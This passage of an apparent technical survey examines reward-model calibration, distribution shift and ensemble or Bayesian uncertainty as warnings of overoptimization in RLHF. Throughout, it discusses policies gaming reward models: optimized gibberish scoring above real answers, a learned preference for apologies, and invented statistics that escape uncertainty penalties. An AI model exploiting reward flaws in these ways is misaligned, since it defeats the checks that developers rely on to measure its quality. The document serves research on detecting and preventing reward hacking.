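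Even without the problem of the constants, the score moves in the wrong direction during optimization, because training a policy to earn higher rewards lowers S and makes the responses look more familiar. If the policy finds a flaw in the reward model that raises the rewards of both responses by 7, S falls by 7. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters gave random text an average reward of −3.4, answers from GPT-5 17.5, and gibberish found by optimization 33.6 or more. The energy score would correctly flag the random text but rate the optimized gibberish as more familiar than GPT-5's answers.

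Reversing the alarm to go off when the energy is unusually low would catch such gibberish, but the alarm would also go off in healthy runs, because rewards rise there too.

### New prompts and new responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between prompt shift, where the prompts differ from those in training, and response shift, where the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source. A policy that trains on a fixed set of prompts mainly causes response shift, the kind that did more harm in the translation test.

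Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. One can still compute a reward from the trained policy,

r(x, y) = β · log(P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)),

where P is the response's probability under the trained policy, P₀ is its probability under the starting policy, and β is a constant. A response thus gets a high reward if DPO made it more likely.

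To create response shift, the team kept the prompts of a public dataset and generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had gone through several rounds of preference optimization. GPT-4 supplied the labels. To create prompt shift, they trained the models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The implied reward models were less accurate than the ordinary ones in both tests. Ordinary reward models also lost accuracy in a broader set of tests on other datasets, where both prompts and responses changed. One based on Gemma-2B fell from 77.5% on familiar data to an average of 65.6% on five other datasets, while its implied counterpart fell from 74.8% to 62.0%.

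Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran the later experiment most similar to the translation test. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 comparisons, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of tests used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and another used math and code problems.

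| Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Rewording or translating the responses lowered the ordinary reward models' accuracy by almost 9 points, a somewhat larger drop than in LeVine and colleagues' test, so using larger language models didn't remove the problem. The implied reward models did better on math and code than on the familiar data, so a shift can hurt one kind of reward model without hurting another.

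Razin and colleagues found a larger difference in a simpler experiment. They trained both kinds of reward model to score short answers that agree with a statement above answers that disagree, and both reached 100% accuracy. When the answers expressed the same opinions in different words, the ordinary reward models stayed at 100%, but the implied ones fell to about 2%, scoring the wrong answer higher almost every time. The implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, whereas the ordinary reward depends on the model's internal representation of the whole response. So how unfamiliar a response is depends on the reward model as well as the text, and a measure of distance that ignores the reward model, such as KL divergence, can't capture it.

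These experiments measured accuracy, so they show only half of the pattern that LeVine and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues do report margins, which hardly changed for reworded responses, but they divided them by the spread of the rewards on each test set. This would hide a general shrinking of the margins, which would show up as lower confidence.

The best evidence on calibration in larger models comes from the process reward models that Park and colleagues tested, which were generally more overconfident on the harder AIME problems. This prompt shift was harmful because a harder math problem lowers the chance that any given solution will succeed, whereas translating a post leaves the better summary just as good. Prompt shift is thus safer than response shift only if the new prompts are about as hard as the old ones.

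Developers can also try to make fewer responses unfamiliar to the reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. These models lost less ranking accuracy when the inputs changed, even in ways not covered by the training. The method makes a reward model more robust, but it doesn't help developers detect the errors that remain.

### Random noise and optimized text

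LeVine and colleagues used random word changes because they could control the amount, and they don't claim that these changes resemble any real shift. The main difference from overoptimization is that optimization selects for the reward model's mistakes, while random changes are independent of them.

Suppose a policy can write many slightly unusual responses to a prompt, all exactly as good as a reference response, so that people prefer each of them half the time. The reward model slightly penalizes the unusual style, and the responses' margins over the reference are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The model gives a randomly chosen response a 35% chance of winning on average, which is 15 percentage points too low. Best-of-100 picks a response with a margin of about 4, which the model gives a 98% chance of winning, 48 points too high. The two errors have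 opposite signs, although the responses are equally unfamiliar in both cases.

As responses became less familiar, the confidence of LeVine and colleagues' reward model at first stayed high while its accuracy fell. This probably also happens with optimized policies, and the effect may well be stronger there, because a KL penalty tends to keep responses fluent and fairly close to ordinary text, where their reward model was most overconfident. The later recovery in calibration is less likely to occur there, because optimization tends to filter out the strange responses that lower the reward model's confidence.

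## Does calibration survive while the policy is being trained?

Training a policy selects for the reward model's mistakes, which translation and random noise do not do. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this error "decision-dependent" because optimization changes which responses the reward model has to extrapolate to. A reward model could therefore stay calibrated on paraphrases and still lose calibration during policy training.

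### How training selects errors

Suppose the reward is on the same scale as true quality, so that r = v + δ, where v is a response's quality and δ is the reward model's error. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the starting policy's responses by exp(r/λ), so k = 1/λ measures the strength of optimization. As k grows, two averages over the policy's responses to a prompt change at these rates:

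- average error: Cov(δ, r) = Var(δ) + Cov(δ, v);
- average quality: Cov(v, r) = Var(v) + Cov(δ, v).

If the errors are independent of quality, the average error can only rise, because a variance is never negative. For example, suppose all responses to a prompt have a quality of 0.5, and the reward model gives half of them 0.6 and the other half 0.4, so its average score is right. With λ = 0.05, the best policy picks from the overrated half 98% of the time. The average score then rises to almost 0.6, even though quality stays at 0.5 and each response keeps the same score.

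Quality falls when its covariance with the reward is negative across the responses the policy currently writes, and the covariance is zero when quality peaks. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt, however large, does not affect how fast reward or quality changes. A badly miscalibrated reward model can therefore be harmless, as long as the responses it scores higher are still better. Real training follows these rates only roughly, but they help explain several of the results below.

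*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a selected error in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contain apologies. If few ordinary responses apologize, this flaw hardly affects calibration on them. Training against the reward model makes apologies common, so the flaw then affects most responses.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

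Most studies measure a reward model's calibration on a fixed set of responses. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor of FuturixAI measured calibration on every response a policy generated during training.

Their reward model was a judge built on a language model with 27 billion parameters. It read a math problem and an answer, and an added output layer gave the probability that the answer was correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted it with Platt scaling. They fitted the two Platt parameters on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They froze the judge after this fit, which lowered a raw probability of 90% to 85%.

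They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers per problem, for 25,600 answers in total. They checked each answer against an answer key, but the result didn't affect the reward. For comparison, they also trained the same policy with a softmax judge, which used the same language model and calibration labels but took its probability from the model's prediction of the next word.

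| Measure | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score during training | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC, correct against incorrect answers | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Lone correct answer among eight ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 afterwards | 76.8% | 75.5% |

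Before training, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 was 72.2%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and training on random rewards raised it to only 72.8%. The decision judge's probabilities thus stayed close to the truth while the policy really improved. The policy's answers also grew by about a quarter, from 837 to 1,056 tokens. This doesn't show that the policy was exploiting a preference for length, because answers grew just as much in the run with the answer key, where longer answers earned no reward unless they were correct.

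Both judges underestimated how often the policy was correct. A likely reason is that only 36% of the calibration answers were correct, while the policy did much better. A Platt fit builds the success rate of its calibration data into the shift, so its estimates tend to be too low for a policy with a higher success rate. The softmax judge's fit also lowered scores more than the other judge's, reducing a raw 90% to 69%.

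The softmax judge had almost twice the calibration error, but the policy trained with it was only 1.3 points worse, a difference within the noise (p = 0.16). The covariances also suggest a small difference. Subtracting the group mean removes any underestimate that all eight answers share, and both judges ranked correct answers above incorrect ones most of the time. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were incorrect, so a better judge could not have helped there.

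The evidence is narrow. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward with one random seed, on one small policy, and only on mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Their own company built the judge they tested, which is about 15 times larger than the policy. A hundred steps is also a short run. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, gold reward didn't peak until about step 240, although steps in different setups are not directly comparable.

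The study's main limitation as evidence about early warning is that accuracy was highest at the end of training, so there was no decline for a change in calibration to precede. The study shows that calibration can persist through a successful run. Testing whether losing calibration gives early warning would require training until accuracy falls, then checking whether the gap between reward and truth had started to change beforehand.

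### Overconfident on hard problems, but still improving

A second set of runs came closer to such a test. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 training steps on only the 1,758 training problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts before training. The reward also gave partial credit for the steps before an answer's first error.

On these problems the judge became overconfident. It gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were, and its ECE was 0.11. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on MATH500 (p = 0.03), compared with 3.1 points for training on the answer key. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, and longer wrong answers earned less reward than shorter ones.

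An alarm set to go off when the reward exceeded the truth by 10 points would therefore have stopped a run in which the policy was still improving. The judge's AUROC was 0.89, so its higher scores still went mostly to correct answers, and an overestimate shared by all answers does no harm by itself. The judge did give a weaker training signal than the answer key would have. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and incorrect ones 0.41, instead of 1 and 0.

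The success rate of the calibration data also explains the direction of this error. The Platt fit came from answers that were right 36% of the time, so it overestimated the chance of being right when only 17% were. The gap between reward and truth can change sign just because the prompts get harder, even if the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. So a developer should compare the gap with its value on the same prompts at the start of training, not with zero.

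Calibration also depended on the subject. The table shows the results when the team applied the calibration fitted on mathematics to answers from other benchmarks. The last column gives the share of correct answers among those the decision judge scored above 0.9 before calibration.

| Benchmark | Answers correct | Decision judge's ECE, raw | After math calibration | Softmax judge's ECE, raw | After math calibration | Correct when scored above 0.9 |
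|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 | 94% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 | 91% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 76% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 | 74% |

The math calibration helped the decision judge on every benchmark but hurt the softmax judge on all four new ones, so whether a Platt fit transfers depends on the model it corrects. Results were weakest on programming, where nearly half of the answers scored above 0.9 and a quarter of those were wrong. Optimization pushes a policy toward such high scores. The judge reads code without running it, so it can miss an edge case that fails a hidden test. All six cases in which Gui and colleagues found top-scoring responses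 to be worse than average also came from the programming benchmark, MBPP+. Refitting on 100 programming answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090, but no policy had yet been trained against the judge on code.

### Why a Bradley-Terry score of 0.90 can mean 0.47

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs. Passing its raw rewards for single answers through a sigmoid gave an average of 0.90, although only 47% of the answers were correct.

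The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so σ(r) isn't a probability that the reward model learned to predict, even though its values look extremely overconfident here. Platt scaling with 100 labels reduced the ECE from 0.455 to 0.073, but the reward model still discriminated less well than the decision judge, with an AUROC of 0.708 against 0.809. The ordinary reward model did better than the decision judge on two benchmarks of preference pairs, the task it was trained for. With the same number of labels, its Brier score on RM-Bench was 0.079, against 0.160 for the judge.

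The team has not trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, so the on-policy results don't carry over to the Bradley-Terry models studied in most work on overoptimization. Questions of correctness have fixed answers, but a preference model has to predict what people like, including stylistic features that a policy can easily exaggerate.

### Do better-calibrated reward models produce better policies?

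Other evidence comes from comparing several reward models and the policies trained with them. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on a mixture of five preference datasets. Ordinary training on the mixture produced accurate but overconfident models. Their method instead reweights the datasets in every batch to limit how much the peculiarities of any one dataset widen the reward margins.

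They then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the chosen responses. GPT-4 compared the two resulting policies. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the result for ordinary training first and reweighted training second.

| Reward model's base | Accuracy | ECE | Policy from reweighted model won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
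| Pythia-1.4B | 64.8% / 64.3% | 0.018 / 0.011 | 44% / 22% / 34% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 66.6% / 65.9% | 0.015 / 0.008 | 45% / 21% / 34% |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.4% / 72.3% | 0.028 / 0.014 | 45% / 23% / 32% |

Accuracy barely differed, but the reward models with lower ECE produced better policies all three times. The same relationship held across reward models trained on two to five datasets. But the calibration errors are all small. Each half of the test data had about 2,300 pairs, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model would have a measured ECE of around 0.01 by chance.

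Calibration itself can't have caused the improvement, because temperature scaling could have lowered the ordinary reward model's ECE without changing which of the four responses it picked. The reweighted models must have ranked Alpaca's responses better in a way that accuracy on the test pairs did not capture. Low ECE was probably a sign of better training. Zeng and colleagues tested only this way of using a reward model and note that the correlation may not extend to others.

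Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning in *SWE-RM*. They trained reward models to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a software problem. Using two early versions to pick the best of several attempts raised the agent's success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, one version gave steady improvement, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The second model's ECE was about three times as high, and its AUROC was also 0.095 lower.

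Calibration could matter directly during policy training, because the size of each reward affects the training signal. But if two reward models differ in both calibration and discrimination, comparing them can't show which property caused a difference in results, and more training data improves both. Shum and colleagues report an ECE of 0.481 for a reward model trained on 500 examples, seven times that of one trained on 100,000, which also separated successful from failed attempts more clearly. Calibration again mattered little when the reward model was used only to select among attempts. Among reward models trained with different shares of successful attempts, one with an ECE of 0.299 raised the stronger agent's success rate to 71.8% with best-of-32, while one with an ECE of 0.121 raised it to 71.0%.

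These comparisons support checking a reward model's ECE before policy training starts, when a developer can still choose a different reward model. They give much less support for using ECE to monitor a single run. Zeng and colleagues measured ECE on fixed test pairs. A frozen reward model has the same ECE on those pairs at step 1 and at step 1,000, so it can't warn that overoptimization is starting during the run.

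Calibration error on the policy's current responses does change during training, but within a run it can rise while quality improves, which is the reverse of the relationship across models. In the earlier example where the reward model overrates 0.1% of responses, the gap between score and quality widens from the start, but quality rises until n is about 35 and only then falls. A developer who expected quality to fall whenever ECE rose would stop the run too early.

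### Refitting on old labels

If calibration worsens because the policy has changed, a developer can refit the reward model to suit the new policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this without new labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that a reward model with limited capacity can't fit all responses equally well, and that training fits it to the starting policy's responses. Unlimited labels on those responses wouldn't fix this, because a different fit would suit the later policy better.

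Their remedy is importance weighting. When they retrain the reward model, each labeled pair counts in proportion to

w = [P_now(A) · P_now(B)] / [P_start(A) · P_start(B)],

where P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current and the starting policy write a response. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts 1.5 times. They also reset the KL penalty, so that it measures distance from the current policy, and then continue training. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, ordinary training first improved the true reward and then made it worse. With a refit after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

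With language models, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and refitted after every 100,000 responses. Training in three stages raised the win rate against reference responses by 3 to 28 points over standard training in all six combinations of model and task. For Pythia-1B on summarization, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. In a longer run, the win rate kept rising through the fourth stage but barely rose in the fifth. Refitting made training about 19% longer.

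It is doubtful how much of this came from the weights. Exact weights vary enormously when the policy has moved far. As a rule of thumb, the method needs around e^(2·KL) labeled pairs, which is roughly 500 million at a KL divergence of 10. The team had 278,496, so they flattened the weights almost completely. With their settings, a pair that has become a million times more likely gets a weight of 1.002, and one that has become a million times less likely gets 0.986.

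An ablation with a single seed suggests the same thing. Standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%, resetting the KL penalty without refitting the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two thirds of the three-stage gain came without any change to the reward model. The rest may come partly from retraining itself, since a new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes and the policy can't keep exploiting the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues report no run that retrained the reward model without weighting the data, and they measured accuracy and gold reward, not calibration.

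In principle, the same weights could be used to estimate on-policy calibration error from old labels, which would give a warning without new labeling. Again, though, the labels cover only the starting policy's outputs. If the policy learns a trick that appears in none of the labeled pairs, reweighting those pairs cannot reveal it.

Other methods update the reward model from the policy's own activity. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lets the reward model use the policy's internal states, which change as the policy does. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model on the policy's own samples and "calibrates" a second output to the average reward of each group of responses. This calibration uses the reward model's own scores and no outside judgment, so it can't show whether people still agree with those scores.

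### Collecting new labels in rounds

The more expensive remedy is to collect new preferences on the current policy's responses. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2022, partly because their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had little data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the method under controlled conditions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a proxy with 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained against the proxy. The latest policy then generated new pairs for the next round, for four rounds in all.

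In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training each new proxy on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest labels also gave a large improvement over the first round, even though those proxies had no more data than the first one. Part of the benefit must therefore come from which responses were labeled, and not just how many.

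Overoptimization persisted in every round. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In each round the two distributions grew apart again as the policy moved far from its starting point, most quickly in the first round. New labels make the reward model reliable near the policy that wrote the labeled responses, but further training moves the policy out of that region.

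The process would settle if the reward model became "performatively stable", a term from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses gives back the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee of reaching such a point doesn't apply, because it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses, and a small change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

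Refitting less often saves work but lets the calibration become more outdated. *C-GRPO* (2026), a method that recalibrates its thresholds at regular intervals during training, bounds how outdated they can become. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps between refits, while the work of refitting is inversely proportional to that number. Refitting a quarter as often therefore saves three quarters of the work and doubles the bound. A square root is expected from Pinsker's inequality, under which the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(KL/2) when the policy moves. This limit is 10 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.02 since the last refit, but 100 points at a divergence of 2, which guarantees nothing. A bound of this kind is therefore useful only if refits are frequent.

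The timing of an alarm also affects what a developer can do next. Wolf and colleagues compared policies that started each round from the original model with policies that continued from the previous round's result. Restarting was the most reliable. Policies that continued after overoptimization did not recover, even with a better reward model, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old starting point and the trained policy helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. A developer whose alarm comes late should therefore return to a checkpoint from before the decline, since new labels and a refitted reward model may not repair the current policy.

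## Do ensembles and Bayesian reward models know when they are wrong?

A reward model's margins often stay large on unfamiliar text, so they can't serve as a warning of overoptimization without new labels. Researchers have therefore built reward models that output both a reward r for each response and an estimate u of the epistemic uncertainty in r. Ideally, u is low for two familiar responses, even if they are close in quality, and high for a response unlike anything in the training data.

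### Where the second number comes from

The most direct method is an ensemble. A developer trains several reward models on the same set of comparisons, giving each one different random starting weights in the final layer and sometimes a different random sample of the data. The average of their scores is the reward estimate r, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty u. Training fits every model to the familiar responses, but it doesn't require their scores to match on unfamiliar ones.

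Storing and running several complete models takes a lot of memory and compute, so some methods share one language model, called the backbone. Several small output networks, called heads, can take the same final internal state as input. Alternatively, each ensemble member can add its own small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to the backbone's layers. Dropout needs only one trained model, which scores the response several times with different random parts switched off, and u is the spread of these scores.

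The spread of rewards across an ensemble can mislead because training determines only the margins between responses to the same prompt, so each member can add a different constant to all of that prompt's rewards. If two members agree on every margin but their constants differ by 5, the standard deviation of a response's reward is 3.5. To address this, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, adds a loss term that keeps each head's rewards near zero. Another option is to measure the spread of the margins over a fixed reference response, which would cancel the constants.

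A Bayesian linear head gets u from a formula. The reward is r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding (the backbone's final internal state for the response) and θ holds the weights of the last layer. The method starts from a normal prior over θ. After training, it approximates the range of weights that still fit the data by a normal distribution around the best fit, with covariance H⁻¹. This is called a Laplace approximation. Here

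H = λI + Σ w · d dᵀ,

where d is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a training pair, λ sets the strength of the prior, and the sum runs over all pairs. The uncertainty of the reward is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Strictly, each pair should have weight w = q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability, but *RewardUQ* omits the weights to save computation. For a given backbone, u then depends only on which pairs the annotators saw, not on which responses they preferred.

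### An example with two dimensions

Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates, which measure how detailed and how humorous a response is. In each of 100 training pairs, the responses differ by one unit of detail and are equally humorous. With λ = 1 and no weights, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If z is the difference between a response and a fixed reference, the formula becomes

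u = √(detail²/101 + humor²).

| Response, compared with the reference | z | u |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more detail | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| Five units more detail | (5, 0) | 0.50 |
| One unit more humor | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| One unit more of both | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| Invented statistics that the embedding registers as one unit of detail | (1, 0) | 0.10 |

The head's uncertainty is ten times as high for humor as for detail, because the training pairs provide no information about how to score humor. Adding four pairs whose responses differ by one unit of humor would lower u for humor from 1.00 to 0.45, regardless of which responses the annotators preferred.

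The invented statistics are just as new to the reward model, but the backbone never learned to distinguish them from real ones. The formula uses only the embedding, so it gives invented statistics the same low uncertainty as ordinary detail. A policy that learns to invent statistics would raise its reward without raising u.

The example also shows a problem with familiar features. Suppose each unit of detail adds 2 to the reward and 0.1 to the uncertainty u. After subtracting a penalty of β · u, each unit adds 2 − 0.1β, so the penalized reward keeps rising with detail if β is below 20 and falls from the first unit if β is above 20. No value of β rewards some detail but penalizes padding, because in a linear head reward and uncertainty grow in proportion along any one direction.

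### Comparing the methods on ordinary pairs

*RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and dropout with 20 random masks applied to the reward implied by DPO. It started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been through large-scale preference training. The adapter ensemble and dropout required too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated it on RewardBench.

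Each method gives an interval from r − βu to r + βu for each response. The prediction for a pair counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. The intervals also give lower and upper bounds on the probability that people prefer one response. The study extends ECE to these bounds by counting only violations, such as an upper bound of 70% when people prefer that response 80% of the time. A method that always gives bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect score, so this measure needs to be paired with one that rewards narrow intervals.

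For this the study uses a ranking score,

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that are confident. Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. If it reported no uncertainty at all and was confident about every pair, its score would rise to 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40. The score can therefore favor a reward model that would be useless as an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs, and they chose each method's settings only from those that kept violations of the bounds rare on validation data.

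The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on the smallest dataset. The backbone's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads, which both leave the backbone frozen, did much better on a Skywork reward model than on an ordinary Qwen3 model. On ordinary Qwen3 models, the adapters and dropout did better than these two methods because they also train the backbone. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to their greater overconfidence.

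These results fit the two-dimensional example, where a head can be uncertain only about features the embedding represents. But the best starting point for RewardBench may not be the best one for detecting overoptimization. A backbone tuned on millions of preferences may discard features that didn't help predict those preferences, and a policy could later exploit one of them. *RewardUQ* can't settle this because it trained no policies, a deliberate choice to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the many other things that affect a training run.

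### Good calibration, uninformative disagreement

The tests that come closest to a warning signal are older and used small models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble's members disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. They fine-tuned reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. Each member of an ensemble started from the same language model, but had its own randomly initialized final layer and was trained on its own random half of the data.

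Human labels are too noisy to show how wrong a probability is for a single pair, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from these probabilities, trained ensembles on part of them, and measured each ensemble's error on a pair as the KL divergence between its probability and the true one. The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' probabilities was about 0.25 for three members and only 0.36 for 42, so the best ensemble's disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

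The reward models' overall probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and more data. A reward model's probabilities can therefore reflect how often it errs without showing which pairs it gets wrong. Labeling the pairs that ensemble members disagreed about most also didn't help. With 4,096 labels, the resulting ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from the same language model, and extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough.

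Monitoring a policy is easier than this test because a monitor can average u over many responses. If the average rises by a fifth of u's standard deviation across responses, a sample of 1,000 will show the change clearly, since the standard error of the average is only 0.03 standard deviations. A weak correlation for single pairs could therefore produce a clear trend over a training run. But a sample that large will also detect small changes in healthy runs, so a clear trend isn't necessarily a sign of error. The pairs that Gleave and Irving tested also came from ordinary summarization models, none of which had been trained against the ensemble.

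### Penalizing disagreement

Most later studies used uncertainty to change what the policy optimizes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with ensembles of five proxy reward models. The members had trained on the same data with different random seeds. The main proxies had 44 million parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the gold reward model 7 billion. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

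- the mean;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Unlike temperature scaling, the second and third can change which response scores highest. For example, if the multiple is 1, a response with a mean of 4 and a variance of 2 scores lower than one with a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, gold reward never declined with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In 3,000 steps of PPO, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels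 needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which also limited the policy's improvement.

An ensemble may not need separate reward models. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three full reward models with three linear heads on one backbone of 1.3 billion parameters. In both cases, they trained policies with PPO on the lowest of the three scores. Gold reward fell when they used a single reward model, and both ensembles prevented this about equally well.

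Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested a Bayesian method in best-of-n. They used LoRA adapters to train a proxy with only 70 million parameters, then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. The formula for u is similar to the linear head's, but it replaces the embedding with the gradient of the reward, which measures how the reward changes with each adapter weight. Because the adapters are inside the network, this version of u may reflect some features that don't show up in the final embedding.

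They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and subtracted a multiple of either the uncertainty u or u² from the reward. Without a penalty, the gold reward of the selected responses began to decline when n, the number of candidates, was large. The penalty improved the results, as did replacing the single reward model with an ordinary ensemble, and combining the penalty with an ensemble worked better than either alone. The penalty lowered the proxy reward most at large n, which suggests that responses selected from many candidates also tend to have high uncertainty. This supports using u as a warning, although they did not test it for that purpose.

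Newer studies also evaluate uncertainty mainly by the resulting policies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, by Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), treats both the features of a response and their weights as random variables. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 40,000 comparisons, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 72.5%; an ordinary ensemble reached 65.2%. In best-of-n sampling, its score tracked the gold reward, while an ordinary reward model's score did not. These results show that the reward model improved, but not whether its uncertainty was highest where it was wrong.

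Penalizing uncertainty is also not always the best way to use it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Gemma 2B on math problems with an ensemble of noisy judges. Training the policy to spread its answers over those that are best under different plausible rewards worked better than using the judges' lowest score, or their mean score minus the standard deviation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative training on a fixed dataset didn't make a policy safer when it later trained against an ensemble of three reward models.

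### Does uncertainty rise as the rewards diverge?

Coste and colleagues did record how the variance within their ensembles changed during PPO.

| Labels | Reward used in training | Variance by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mean | Almost 3 times the initial value |
| Clean | Mean minus variance penalty | Slightly higher |
| 25% wrong | Mean | About 2.5 times the initial value |
| 25% wrong | Mean minus variance penalty | About 1.2 times the initial value |

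Disagreement within the ensemble, measured by variance, rose when the policy was free to exploit the reward model. But the variance started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so a fixed threshold chosen for one run would not work for the other. A threshold relative to the starting value would work better.

Ensemble variance can also rise because the rewards rise. Suppose the members rank all responses identically but score them on slightly different scales, so that the standard deviation of their margins over a reference is 10% of the average margin. If training raises the average margin from 2 to 3.5, the variance roughly triples, from 0.04 to 0.12, even though the rankings still match. This would happen in a healthy run too. Dividing the standard deviation by the average margin would remove the effect.

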